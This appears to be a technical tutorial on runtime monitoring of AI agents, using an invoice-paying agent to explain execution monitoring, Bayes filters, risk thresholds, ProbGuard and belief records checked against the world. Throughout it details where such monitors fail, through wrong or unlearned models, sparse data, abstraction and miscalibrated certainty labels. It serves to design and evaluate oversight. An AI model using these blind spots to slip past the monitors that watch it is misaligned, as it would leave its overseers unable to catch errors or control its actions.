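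HoldsAt(*f*, *t*₂) ← Happens(*e*, *t*₁) ∧ Initiates(*e*, *f*, *t*₁) ∧ *t*₁ < *t*₂ ∧ ¬Clipped(*t*₁, *f*, *t*₂).

A fluent *f* holds at time *t*₂ if an earlier event made it true and no event in between made it false ("clipped" it).

For invoice 7, the bank feed provides Happens(payByHand(7), 10:02), and the model includes the fact that this event initiates paid(7). No reversal is on record, so HoldsAt(paid(7), 10:06) follows from the rule. If the monitor can read only the ledger, it doesn't detect the payment until the next morning. It then adds one event with the time 10:02, and its conclusion about 10:06 changes from unpaid to paid. In the situation calculus, the same correction requires inserting an action into the middle of a history and rebuilding everything after it.

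It is sensible to store both when each event happened and when the monitor received the report of it. An auditor needs the first time to check whether the 10:06 payment was a duplicate, and the second to judge whether the agent should have known.

The rule assumes that no interruption occurred if none was recorded, so when the log misses one, the rule gives a wrong conclusion with no sign of uncertainty. A reasonable arrangement for this agent is to keep the log as timed events, store the current state as a set updated by add and delete lists, and use the situation calculus only to prove properties of the design.

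### Predict, compare, explain, recover

*Execution monitoring* uses an action model while the agent is running. At 10:04, two minutes after the colleague's payment by hand, the agent pays invoice 6. The monitor goes through four steps:

1. *Predict.* Paying invoice 6 makes paid(6) true and leaves all other fluents alone. In particular, invoice 7 should still be unpaid.
2. *Compare.* The monitor queries the bank and finds both invoices paid. The mismatch is in a fact that the agent's action should not have touched, which is why the predictions of non-change matter.
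3. *Explain.* According to the successor state axiom, only pay(7) or payByHand(7) can have caused this. The trace contains no payment of invoice 7 by the agent, so the likely explanation is a payment by hand.
4. *Recover.* The agent's remaining plan includes paying invoice 7, so the plan has to change. If the colleague had paid an invoice outside the batch, the agent could have carried on.

The explanation is reliable only if the list of causes is complete and the sensor reading is correct. A wrong bank record would produce the same mismatch, and handling that possibility properly requires probabilities.

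De Giacomo and colleagues define these steps precisely for Golog, a robot programming language whose basic actions have effects defined in the situation calculus. Their monitor runs after every action or test in the program. If an outside event has occurred, the monitor checks whether the remaining program can still finish with its goal satisfied. If it can, the program continues unchanged. Otherwise, a simple planner looks for a shortest sequence of actions that would make the remaining program workable again if run before it, trying single actions first, then pairs, and so on. The programmer has to end the program with a test for the goal, so that a repaired program can't end in an unintended state.

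They demonstrated this in a simulation where a robot stacks lettered blocks to spell "rome" or "paris" while a person types in disturbances. No block has a "p", so the robot builds "rome". The first disturbance covers some of the blocks the robot could use, but enough others remain free, so the monitor does nothing. The second covers the last free "o", and the monitor inserts one action, moving an "r" block back to the table. Finally, the person piles three blocks on the "o" that the robot is about to move, and the monitor inserts three actions to clear them. The program itself contains no instructions for dealing with interference.

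The example also shows why looking ahead helps. A "brave" interpreter commits to the first available action, so it could stack "s", "i", "r" and "a" and then get stuck because there is no "p". A "cautious" one commits to an action only after checking that the rest of the program can finish. But the cautious version can't handle programs that gather information as they run, because the results of a query aren't available in advance. That makes it unsuitable for most agents built on language models, including the invoice agent.

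The monitor treats outside events as either harmless or harmful, which is a serious weakness in an office. Suppose the agent's plan contains pay(7) with the planner's precondition unpaid(7), and the agent can ask the bank to reverse payments. After the colleague pays invoice 7, unpaid(7) is false and the plan can't continue as written. The shortest repair is to reverse the colleague's payment and then pay the invoice again. De Giacomo and colleagues acknowledge that their recovery procedure doesn't recognise events that help achieve the goal. Before repairing the plan, a monitor for the invoice agent should check whether part of the goal already holds.

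They also assume that the robot observes every outside event. Usually a monitor sees only the effects, as when the bank lists invoice 7 as paid without identifying who paid it. To handle this, the paper adds one fictitious action per fluent, whose only effect is to flip that fluent's value. The monitor compares predicted and sensed values and infers which fictitious actions must have "happened". This is enough to correct the state, but it doesn't identify what caused the change.

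### The same logic on board an aircraft

The Golog work ran only in simulation, but execution monitoring has also run on real aircraft. Doherty, Kvarnström and Heintz (2009), in *A temporal logic-based planning and execution monitoring framework for unmanned aircraft systems*, used modified Yamaha RMAX helicopters with three computers on board. In their scenario, helicopters search for injured people after a tsunami and deliver food and medical supplies. They tested the system in real flights and in simulations connected to the flight hardware.

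A planner produces the mission plan in Temporal Action Logic, a logic for actions and change over time. During the flight, a program called DyKnow turns sensor data into a sequence of logical states. The monitor checks these states against formulas, written in the same logic, that describe how the aircraft and its surroundings should behave. It updates its verdict as each state arrives so that it can detect violations promptly.

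Unlike the Golog monitor, which only reacts when the rest of the program can no longer succeed, the aircraft's monitor can check a condition throughout a stretch of time, whether or not the plan still looks workable. Because the plan and the formulas share one logic, software can also extract some of these conditions from the plan. For example, suppose the agent in an invoice plan obtains an approval at 9:15 and relies on it when it pays at 10:06. Software could use the first step's add list and the second step's precondition to derive the condition that the approval must hold from 9:15 until the payment.

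DyKnow also lets a component declare how old its data may be and how to fill in missing values. If the invoice monitor required payment data no more than a minute old, the ledger would fail that requirement at 10:05 because its data is imported overnight. The monitor could then treat "unpaid" as unknown instead of as a fact. This feature is easy to copy, and it would have caught the problem with invoice 7 without any improvement to the monitor's logic.

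### State changes proposed by a language model

Agents built on language models often work in environments for which nobody has written an action model, such as a web shop or a computer terminal. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Trace2Env, which builds such a model from recorded traces. It is meant to simulate environments for training and testing agents. It doesn't monitor live agents, but a monitor could use its method of updating a state almost unchanged.

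Trace2Env uses the traces to derive a schema of typed state variables, each marked as changeable or fixed. It also derives rules about the effects of actions, and marks each rule as supported, tentative or conflicted. During a simulation, a language model reads the agent's action and proposes a response to the agent and a list of state changes. Ordinary code applies the changes to a copy of the state and checks them against the schema, the rules and any constraints. The code commits the changes to the real state only if they pass. If they fail, the agent still receives the response, but the real state does not change.

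To test whether this keeps a simulation faithful over many steps, Long and colleagues had an agent solve tasks inside the simulator and then replayed its actions in the real environment. They used 100 tasks in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and 40 in SciWorld, a text-based science laboratory. They compared the simulator with a language model that predicts each response directly from a prompt.

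| Environment | Simulator | Success in the simulator | Success when replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Direct prompting | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld | Trace2Env | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld | Direct prompting | 92.5% | 45% |
| SciWorld | Trace2Env | 87.5% | 60% |

Agents that worked in the real environments from the start succeeded on 93% and 85% of the tasks. The directly prompted simulator therefore looks excellent when judged by its own output but is almost useless in ALFWorld. In one run, the agent used a "put" command that the game doesn't support. The prompted model responded as if the object had moved, and every later response was consistent with that false state. Trace2Env correctly predicted that nothing would happen and kept the object in the inventory, and the agent later found the right command. A monitor that relied on a language model's running summary of events could go wrong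 in the same way, and checking the summary for internal consistency would not reveal the error.

The replay results don't show how much of the gain comes from checking the state changes, because Trace2Env also had the learned rules and examples from earlier traces. The only direct measurement in the paper comes from a separate test of predicting single terminal responses, where removing the state tracking lowered the score by about 1 point out of 100, with a standard error of 0.8. That test probably understates the value of a stored state, since each prediction starts from a real history.

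The checks can also miss errors, because the code accepts any change the language model proposes that has the right type and breaks no constraint, even when no learned rule supports it. In the terminal environment, only 3 of 12 candidate rules were reliable enough to execute. "Invoice 7: paid = true" has the right type whether or not anyone has paid, so a monitor would need a stricter constraint, for example that "paid" can become true only in a step that contains a bank reference. Trace2Env discards rejected changes, which is reasonable in a simulation, but in an accounts office a badly formed proposal may describe a real payment. It would be safer for a monitor to mark the fact as unknown and query the bank.

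In Trace2Env, a missing entry in the state means "unknown", whereas in STRIPS it means "false". "Unknown" is usually the better interpretation for a monitor that observes only part of the environment.

### Having a machine write the model

Writing an action model takes some expertise, but there seems to be a strong case against having a language model produce the PDDL from the company's instructions. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues report that only 24.8% to 34.2% of such translations were semantically correct on one benchmark. They warn that checking an agent against a model with wrong preconditions and effects gives false assurance.

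The warning is right in principle, but the figure comes from Zuo and colleagues, who measured something narrower. They supplied the domain file, with its preconditions and effects, and asked language models to write only the problem file, which contains the initial state and the goal. GPT-4o scored 24.8% without training on the task, and Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, scored 34.2% after training on it, so the two numbers aren't the ends of a range of uncertainty. Both models date from 2024.

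The study's most useful result is the gap between how many problem files were solvable and how many were correct. Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% were readable and 94.4% were solvable, meaning that some plan reached the stated goal, but nearly 70% of all its files were solvable descriptions of the wrong task. If the company wants ten invoices paid and the file's goal lists nine, a planner will find a valid plan for paying nine.

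To detect such errors, Zuo and colleagues convert the generated file and a reference file into graphs of objects and facts. They add to each goal the facts that must be true whenever it is reached, then check whether the objects can be matched so that the two graphs are identical. The files can therefore be worded differently and still match, as long as they describe the same task. The test covers three domains (stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and a simplified version of painting floor tiles), with descriptions generated from templates. Many of the errors were fairly shallow. For example, the models often added object types that the supplied domain didn't have, and scores rose considerably when the researchers ignored this mistake.

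Newer systems do much better at producing plans that work. In *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes both files, runs a planner, and revises the files in response to errors. Its plans worked in 89.6% of 106 test problems, compared with 74.5% for the best language model that planned directly. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), a pipeline using GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of four planning tasks and over 90% in the fourth.

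These figures can't replace the older ones, because a plan can work even if the model behind it is incorrect. Laule and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim their files are equivalent to the reference versions. A model of the accounts office that omitted reversals would pass every test in which the bank never reverses a payment. A planner might never need reversals, but a monitor would, because it has to predict the state after whatever event occurs.

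Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) studied this gap with more recent models in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*. They accepted a problem file only if it was readable, matched the domain, led to a valid plan and passed review by a second language model. Acceptance and agreement with the reference file still often diverged. Most of their runs used GPT-4.1 mini, but the pattern was the same with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Acceptance was often high, while agreement varied more, especially for PDDL 2.1, which includes times and numbers. This matters for the invoice agent because *n*(7) is a number. However, a difference from the reference isn't always an error, because one task can have several correct encodings. Exact equivalence could be checked in only some of the domains.

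None of these studies measured how well a machine-written action model predicts the states of a running agent, although a monitor relies on those predictions. A company can measure this itself, since the accounts office has only a dozen or so actions. A language model can draft the action model, and an engineer can review it line by line. The engineer can then run last month's recorded actions through it and compare the predicted state of each invoice with the audited accounts. The test should include reversals, withdrawn approvals and manual payments, because an action model can get these wrong and still predict an ordinary day perfectly.

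## Estimating a state that is only partly visible

When execution monitoring found that invoice 7 was paid although the agent had not paid it, the explanation relied on the bank's record being correct. Sometimes the available records don't show what happened. Suppose the agent sends a payment request and it times out before a reply arrives. The bank may have rejected the payment, or it may have moved the money and the reply got lost. This environment is *partially observable*, meaning that different environment states can produce the same observations.

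Ferrando proves that a monitor can always return the exact answer if and only if any two histories that look the same to it require the same answer. For example, "paid, then timed out" and "rejected, then timed out" look the same to the monitor, but a second payment request is harmless only after the rejection. The monitor could block every retry, which would prevent duplicate payments but leave some invoices unpaid. To do better, it needs to estimate how likely each history is.

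### The Bayes filter

The standard model for this situation is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving* traces it to work by Åström in 1965 and Sondik in 1971. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) applied techniques from operations research to choosing good actions in partially observable environments.

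*Partial Observability*, a set of lecture slides by Sutton and Barto, builds the POMDP from a Markov decision process, which has states, actions, rewards and a transition function *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), the probability that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s*′. A POMDP adds a set of observations and an observation function *O*(*a*, *s*′, *o*), the probability of observing *o* when action *a* has led to state *s*′. A monitor doesn't choose the agent's actions, so it can ignore the rewards. It needs *T*, which is an action model whose effects are probabilistic, and *O*, which describes how reliable its evidence is.

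The monitor's estimate is a *belief state*, *b*, which gives each possible environment state a probability based on everything the monitor has observed. It is separate from the agent's own belief, which may be quite different. The *Bayes filter* updates the belief state in two steps after each action:

1. *Prediction.* Work out where the action could have led: *p*(*s*′) = Σₛ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *b*(*s*).
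2. *Correction.* Multiply each prediction by the probability of the observation in that state, then rescale so that the results add up to 1: *b*′(*s*′) = *O*(*a*, *s*′, *o*) *p*(*s*′) / *Z*.

The divisor *Z* is the sum of *O*(*a*, *s*′, *o*) *p*(*s*′) over all states *s*′. It is the probability the model assigned to the observation before it arrived, so a very small *Z* means the observation was surprising.

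The filter needs only the previous belief state, the latest action and the latest observation, so the monitor never has to reread the trace. This works because of the *Markov assumption* that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The prediction step can also account for outside events. For example, if colleagues pay 1% of outstanding invoices by hand in a given hour, *T* can include that rate.

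### A payment that times out

Suppose 95% of an agent's payment requests succeed. The call times out for 2% of the requests that succeed and 60% of those that fail. After a timeout, the monitor checks the ledger. The agent's payments usually reach the ledger within minutes, so when a payment has gone through, the ledger shows it 90% of the time. When the payment has failed, the ledger still shows it 1% of the time.

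| Step | Paid | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction after the request | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Probability of a timeout in this state | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Product of the two | 0.019 | 0.030 |
| Belief state after the timeout | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Probability that the ledger shows no payment | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Belief state if the ledger shows none | 0.06 | 0.94 |

The fourth row comes from dividing each product by their sum, 0.049. Timeouts are thirty times more common among failures, but so many more payments succeed than fail that 39% of timed-out payments have gone through. If the ledger shows a payment, the probability that it went through rises to 0.98.

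Out of 1,000 payments, about 49 time out, and 19 of those have gone through. An agent that retries after every timeout would pay about 18 invoices twice. If it retries only when the ledger shows no payment, the number falls to about two.

Whether checking the ledger again helps depends on why it misses payments. If it misses them at random, a second empty result reduces the probability from 6% to 0.6%. If it misses them because of a posting delay, a query one minute later will probably also return nothing, so the probability should stay close to 6%.

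### Checking a rule against a belief state

A monitor that checks the rule against only the most probable state does not account for the chance that this state is wrong. After the timeout, the most probable state is "unpaid", so this monitor would allow the retry, leaving the company with a 37% chance of a duplicate payment (0.39 × 0.95).

A better method is to calculate the *risk*:

*R* = Σₛ *b*(*s*) *r*(*s*),

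where *r*(*s*) is the probability of breaking the rule from state *s* within some chosen period. If the agent is about to retry, *r* is 0.95 when the invoice is already paid and 0 when it isn't. After the timeout, this gives the 37% above. After an empty ledger result, it gives just under 6%, so a monitor with a 5% limit would still block the payment, while one with a 10% limit would allow it.

*Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) defines a trace as unsafe if its risk exceeds an acceptable threshold, and a monitor as correct if it raises an alarm on every unsafe trace. Such a monitor can still raise a false alarm or fail to warn of a duplicate, because its alarms depend on the risk given the evidence.

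Many rules depend on history, so the monitor also has to track the past events that matter to each rule. For "pay no invoice twice", it can attach a payment count to each possible state. If the agent retries after the timeout and the bank accepts the second request, the count is 2 with probability 0.39, which violates the rule, and 1 with probability 0.61. A verdict of "violated" is permanent when the state is certain, but an estimated probability of violation can fall again, for example if the next day's bank statement lists only one payment.

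### Filling gaps in a trace

Recording every event slows a program down, so some monitors switch recording off for short periods, which leaves gaps in the trace. In *Runtime Verification with State Estimation*, Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues (2011) estimate the probability that a run with such gaps satisfies a rule.

The method uses a *hidden Markov model*, in which an unseen state changes according to fixed probabilities and each state produces observable events with fixed probabilities. This resembles a POMDP without actions or rewards. The model is learned from complete traces recorded beforehand. The rule is expressed as a small state machine that ends in an accepting state if the run satisfies the rule.

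The monitor keeps a probability for every pair of a hidden state and a rule state. When an event arrives, the rule's state machine moves to its next state, and the monitor updates the probabilities as in the Bayes filter. In a gap, the monitor considers every event that could have occurred and weights each one by its probability. If the length of the gap is unknown, the monitor also averages over the possible lengths.

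In the paper's example model of a Mars rover, the rover sends a command to an instrument, which then has a 93% chance of reporting a result. The result is a success 97% of the time. If the log is missing the one event after the command, that event was a success with probability 0.93 × 0.97 ≈ 0.90. A monitor that skipped the gap would not detect a success and might report a violation.

Stoller and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated rover traces, each containing 200 commands. The rule was that every command must eventually succeed without failing first. They learned the probabilities from half of the traces, replaced 47% of events with gaps, and grouped the remaining traces by the estimated probability of satisfying the rule. In each group, they compared the average estimate with the fraction of traces that satisfied the rule. The average difference was 0.0205, compared with 0.3135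 when they checked the rule ignoring the gaps.

This is a strong result, but the test was easier than real monitoring. The researchers gave the monitor the position and length of every gap and used the original traces to assign each missing event to the right command. A real monitor would have to estimate both. The measure also reflects only whether the probabilities are right on average, so a monitor that gave every trace the overall satisfaction rate would score almost perfectly without identifying any bad runs.

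### Predicting an unsafe state with ProbGuard

State estimation tells a monitor what has probably happened so far. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, describe a monitor that estimates what is likely to happen next, so that it can intervene before the agent reaches an unsafe state. Building and running it takes four steps:

1. *Abstract the runs into states.* Engineers choose a few yes-or-no conditions that matter for safety. For a household robot that must not leave the stove on and stay away too long, these are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away longer than the limit. With *n* conditions there are at most 2ⁿ abstract states, and engineers remove impossible ones.
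2. *Learn the transition probabilities.* The system counts how often each abstract state followed each other one in recorded runs. In the paper's example, 31 of 184 transitions from "stove off, robot in kitchen" led to "stove on", a probability of 16.85%. Transitions missing from the recordings would get a probability of zero, so the method normally adds 1 to the count of every transition that engineers consider possible.
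3. *Calculate the chance of reaching an unsafe state.* Write *q*(*s*) for this chance from state *s*. It is 1 in an unsafe state, 0 wherever no path leads to one, and otherwise the average over the next states: *q*(*s*) = Σ *P*(*s*, *s*′) *q*(*s*′). A model checker solves these equations.
4. *Compare with a threshold.* During the run, the monitor looks up the current abstract state. If the probability of staying safe, 1 − *q*(*s*), is below a threshold θ, it stops the agent or adds a warning to the agent's prompt.

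Suppose that in recorded runs the invoice agent retries immediately after 30% of timeouts and checks the bank after the other 70%. If checking always prevents a duplicate, the chance of a duplicate after a timeout is 0.30 × 0.39 × 0.95 ≈ 0.11. The probability of staying safe is 0.89, so a monitor with θ = 0.9 would intervene as soon as the timeout occurred, before the agent had decided what to do.

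How far ahead the monitor looks strongly affects when it raises an alarm. Each new payment has roughly a 0.5% chance of timing out and leading to a duplicate. Over 100 payments, the chance of at least one duplicate is 42%, so a monitor that looked to the end of the batch would raise an alarm before the agent had done anything. Looking only a few steps ahead is more useful for an agent that runs all day.

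Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated household tasks, with an agent based on GPT-4o mini. They learned each model from 30 recorded runs.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
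| Add a warning to the prompt, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting prevents nearly all unsafe behaviour, but mainly because it stops the agent from doing most of its work. Warnings give a much better trade-off between safety and completed work. The 65.37% reduction in unsafe behaviour that Dantas and colleagues cite in their survey as evidence for runtime monitoring comes from the warning setting, tested on one older model in one simulator.

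A second test used Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model, in seven simulated traffic scenarios. ProbGuard gave a warning before the violation in all seven. At θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms, and its average warning came between 6 and 16 seconds ahead in four scenarios. In the other three the average was less than a second, and in one of these it was only 0.01 seconds, which is shorter than the roughly 0.1 seconds a single check took. At θ = 0.7 the longest average warning was 38.66 seconds, but the monitor also flagged every safe run. A monitor that always raised an alarm would do equally well, so only the results at θ = 0.3 are good evidence that the predictions work.

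Thirty runs is a small sample for learning probabilities. An event that happens in 5% of runs has a 21% chance of not appearing in 30 independent runs. According to the paper's calculations, the driving models need 185 to 1,016 runs to estimate the probability of reaching an unsafe state to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The household models need between 530 and about 100,000 runs for a stronger guarantee that covers a wide range of properties.

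Recording more runs improves the probability estimates only if future runs resemble the recorded ones. ProbGuard learns its probabilities before deployment and doesn't update them. If the company switches to a language model that retries after 80% of timeouts, the real probability of staying safe drops from 0.89 to about 0.70, but the monitor still reports 0.89. Adding warnings to the prompt also changes the agent's behaviour, so recordings of unwarned agents predict its behaviour less reliably.

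The abstraction can also omit information that affects what the agent does next. If an agent is more likely to retry after its third timeout than after its first, but both have the same abstract state, the monitor uses one average probability for both. Wang and colleagues point out that their statistical guarantees don't cover this error. They also assume that ProbGuard can observe the current abstract state. If a monitor can't tell whether an invoice has been paid, it would have to combine the two methods by calculating *q*(*s*) for each possible state and averaging the results, weighted by each state's probability in the belief state.

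### Exact and approximate filters

Exact filtering is easy when there are few states. But with three yes-or-no facts for each of ten invoices, storing one belief state takes about 8.6 gigabytes at eight bytes per number. Each additional fact doubles this, so a belief state for twenty invoices is far too large to store.

A *factored* approximation keeps a separate table for each invoice. Ten tables of eight entries need only 80 numbers, but they can't represent connections between invoices. Suppose the agent pays invoices 7 and 8 in one request that either succeeds or fails as a whole, and the request times out. The true probabilities are 0.39 that both are paid and 0.61 that neither is. Separate tables treat the two payments as independent, so they imply a 47% chance that exactly one went through, even though that can't happen. They also can't represent the fact that finding invoice 7 in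 the ledger is good evidence that invoice 8 was paid too. A joint table of 64 entries for these two invoices fixes both problems.

A *particle filter* represents the belief state as a sample of perhaps 1,000 guesses about the state of all the invoices. It simulates the latest action in each guess, weights each result by how well it fits the new observation, and draws a fresh sample in proportion to the weights. This handles connections between invoices without a huge table. Its main weakness is that it can miss rare states. If a state has a probability of 1 in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 guesses contains it. In that case, the filter can't give the state more weight even if later evidence points strongly to it.

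Deleting small probabilities from an exact filter causes the same problem. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) gives an example in which deleting one possibility makes the next observation appear impossible, and shows that the resulting risk estimate can be arbitrarily far from the correct one. A designer who has to drop some states should therefore consider how harmful they are as well as how likely.

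Junges and colleagues also address cases where nobody knows the transition probabilities. In their example, a plane tracks a maintenance vehicle near the runway with an imprecise camera, and the engineers have too little data to say how likely each of the vehicle's possible movements is. The monitor therefore calculates the risk for every way the vehicle might behave and reports the highest. A company could do the same if it didn't know how often its staff pay invoices by hand.

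This caution can make filtering take much more computation, because the monitor has to track a set of belief states instead of one. The paper includes models with 2*n* + 1 states that require 2ⁿ belief states, so a model with only 61 states can require more than a billion. Junges and colleagues instead expand the model along the observed trace and pass it to a model checker. The running time grows only polynomially, although memory use still increases with the length of the trace.

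Exact filtering within each invoice is a reasonable choice for the invoice agent, with joint tables for invoices that share a request. A particle filter makes more sense when many facts affect one another, as in a warehouse where one blocked aisle delays dozens of deliveries.

### When another query is worth its cost

A monitor can often reduce its uncertainty by querying another system, but queries take time and may cost money. A query is useful only if at least one possible result would change what the monitor does.

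Suppose a duplicate payment costs the company $100 to sort out, an unpaid invoice incurs a $20 late fee and, for simplicity, a retry after the timeout always succeeds. Without a query, allowing the retry has an expected cost of 0.39 × $100 = $39, while blocking it has an expected cost of 0.61 × $20 ≈ $12, so the monitor should block it.

If the monitor checks the ledger first, it can allow the retry when the ledger shows no payment and block it otherwise. Two things can go wrong:

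- The bank made the payment but the ledger doesn't show it. This has a probability of 0.39 × 0.10 ≈ 0.039 and costs $100, which adds $3.88 to the expected cost.
- The bank didn't make the payment but the ledger shows one. This has a probability of 0.61 × 0.01 ≈ 0.006 and costs $20, which adds $0.12.

The expected cost falls from about $12.24 to $4.00, so the query is worth paying for if it costs less than about $8.24.

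Now suppose a duplicate payment costs $1,000. An empty ledger result reduces the probability that the payment went through from 39% to 6%, but retrying would still have an expected cost of about $60, against $19 for waiting. The monitor would block the retry whatever the ledger showed, so the query is worth nothing for this decision. The monitor needs a more accurate source, such as the bank's payment status. The same reasoning applies to agents that query their environment before acting.

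A monitor that follows many rules at once also has to select which ones to record events for. Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues, on a page also titled *Runtime Verification with State Estimation*, describe a system that estimates how likely each rule is to be violated soon. It uses these estimates to switch event recording on or off for each rule while keeping the total overhead near a target. An accounts office also needs to consider the amount of money involved, because a 2% chance of a duplicate on a $50,000 invoice usually deserves more attention than a 10% chance on a $50 one.

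### Wrong models and surprising observations

The Bayes filter gives correct probabilities only if its model is correct. Suppose the engineers forgot that colleagues can pay invoices by hand, so the transition model gives this event a probability of zero. A colleague pays invoice 7 at 10:02. The monitor then checks a bank feed that, like the ledger, shows a payment 90% of the time when one was made and 1% of the time when none was. The feed shows a payment, but the monitor still calculates that invoice 7 is unpaid with probability 1. More evidence can't change this, because the filter updates the probability of payment by multiplying it, and that probability is zero.

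Giving payments by hand even a small probability would fix this. If that probability is 1%, one report of a payment raises the probability that invoice 7 is paid to 48%, and a second independent report raises it to 99%. Engineers should therefore avoid assigning zero probability to anything that could physically happen.

Nonzero probabilities can also be misleading if they are estimated from too little data. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, compared ordinary hidden Markov models with models that store a range for each probability. The ranges are wide where data is scarce, and the monitor reports the highest risk they allow. In a simulation of one robot avoiding another, the ordinary monitor underestimated the risk on almost half the traces, usually by a small amount, while the monitor with ranges almost always overestimated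 it. In a model built to contain rarely visited regions, the ordinary monitor rated some high-risk traces as low-risk.

The extra safety from ranges takes more computation. For a model with 2,161 states, an estimate took 20 milliseconds with ranges and 1.8 milliseconds without them. Learning and testing on the largest model, with 21,520 states, did not finish within 12 hours. Ranges also can't make up for a missing variable. When the researchers withheld part of the state in a snakes-and-ladders game, the monitor with ranges underestimated some risks too.

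A monitor can detect many model errors by tracking *Z*, the probability it assigned to each observation beforehand. In the example with no payments by hand, each report of a payment for invoice 7 has a *Z* of 0.01. Three independent reports would have a combined probability of one in a million, which is strong evidence that the model is wrong. If the three reports repeat a single bank record, they count as only one unlikely observation. If *Z* is zero, the correction step would divide by zero, so the monitor should report a fault in the model instead of an estimate.

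One unlikely observation usually proves little, because unlikely events happen regularly in a long run. The model predicts a timeout for 4.9% of payments, so one timeout is no cause for concern. But if 15 of the last 100 payments timed out, the probability of seeing at least that many by chance would be about 1 in 9,000.

This shows that the model no longer fits, but not which part has changed. The network may be slower, with 12% of successful payments now timing out instead of 2%, or the bank may be rejecting 21% of payments instead of 5%. Either change would make about 14% of payments time out, but a retry is much more likely to duplicate a payment if the network is slow. The probability that a timed-out payment went through is 0.79 in that case, compared with 0.11 if the bank is rejecting more payments. The monitor should stop using its old estimate of 0.39 and block automatic retries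 until someone has checked the timed-out payments against the bank statement.

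## Comparing the agent's stated beliefs with the world

The Bayes filter gives the monitor its own estimate of whether invoice 7 is paid. To detect a false belief, the monitor also needs to know what the agent believes, and an ordinary agent's beliefs are scattered across hours of messages, plans and tool results. One solution is to make the agent keep a written record of its beliefs, one per entry, and update it after every observation. Software can then look up any entry and check it against the environment.

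The record of the agent's beliefs should exclude plans. "Pay invoice 7 next" is neither true nor false, so no query can check it. Mixing plans with beliefs can also cause mistakes, because an agent that writes "invoice 7: paying now" may later read the line as evidence that it has paid.

### A sample record and one comparison

At 10:05, just after the agent queries the ledger, its record might contain these entries:

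| Belief | Certainty | Evidence | Data current to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice 6 is paid | Confirmed | Bank reference from the agent's own payment | 10:04 |
| Invoice 7 is approved | Almost certain | Manager's approval | 9:15 |
| Invoice 7 is unpaid | Confirmed | Ledger query at 10:05 | Last night's import |
| Invoice 9 is disputed | Possible | Ambiguous email from the supplier | 9:40 |

The agent now proposes to pay invoice 7. The monitor holds the request briefly and goes through five steps:

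1. *Select.* The company's rules allow the payment only if invoice 7 is approved and unpaid, so the monitor looks up those two entries.
2. *Translate.* It converts each entry into a fluent, so "invoice 7 is unpaid" becomes "paid(7) is false". Ordinary code can do this if the entries follow a fixed format.
3. *Query.* It checks the approval log and the bank's payment feed. Another ledger query would only return the data the agent has already seen.
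4. *Compare.* The approval still stands, but the feed shows a payment for invoice 7. On the earlier assumptions about the feed and payments by hand, this one report makes it 48% likely that invoice 7 is paid, while the agent's entry is "confirmed unpaid".
5. *Resolve.* A 48% chance of a duplicate is too high, so the monitor checks the bank's payment status. If this confirms the payment, the software corrects the entry, adds the new source and time, and has the agent plan again.

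This procedure finds false entries but not missing ones. If the record has no entry on whether invoice 7 is approved, the monitor should treat the agent's belief as unknown and check that the agent looks up the approval status before paying.

### Graded certainty

*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) splits an agent into two language models. After each observation, a belief model rewrites a record of the agent's beliefs, using the goal, the previous record and the new observation. A policy model then chooses an action from the goal, the record and the latest observation, without seeing the earlier history. The belief model's prompt forbids plans, intentions and recommended commands. It requires entries on the agent's location, the known exits, relevant objects, what the agent is carrying and progress on each sub-goal. Every entry has one of seven labels: confirmed, almost certain,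 probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train both models on one type of text adventure game, then tested them on three. The base models had 3 and 4 billion parameters. The smaller model won 72.8% of games on average, compared with 59.5% for the best alternative method, and the larger one won 79.3%, compared with 74.0%. But on cooking games the larger model won 69.0%, about the same as before training (69.5%) and less than an agent trained to act directly without a record (75.5%).

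The grades themselves helped. When the researchers allowed only two labels, confirmed and unknown, average success fell to 68.3% for the smaller model and 65.3% for the larger.

A monitor also needs data on how often entries with each label are true. Singh and colleagues assigned each label a probability and calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). Lower scores are better, and assigning every claim a probability of 50% gives a score of 0.25. The score improved from 0.40 at the start of a game to about 0.28 after 14 steps. That is still worse than the chance level of 0.25, although the paper describes it as being well below that level.

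Much of the problem probably comes from the conversion, which treats "unknown" as a probability of about zero. Claims labelled "unknown" were true 68% of the time in early steps and 54% in later ones. Treating them as certainly false gives an average score of 0.68 in the early steps, whereas a probability of 50% would give 0.25. The training may also encourage excessive caution, because one of its rewards is highest when the labels are spread evenly, regardless of the evidence.

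The top labels were much more reliable. At least 95% of "confirmed" claims and 91% of "almost certain" claims were true, according to a language model that compared them with the true state of the game. A company should measure these rates on its own audited traces and use them in place of the labels' nominal probabilities. Even at 95%, a record with thirty "confirmed" entries would contain an average of 1.5 false ones, so the monitor can't skip an entry just because the agent labeled it "confirmed".

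### Choosing which entries to check

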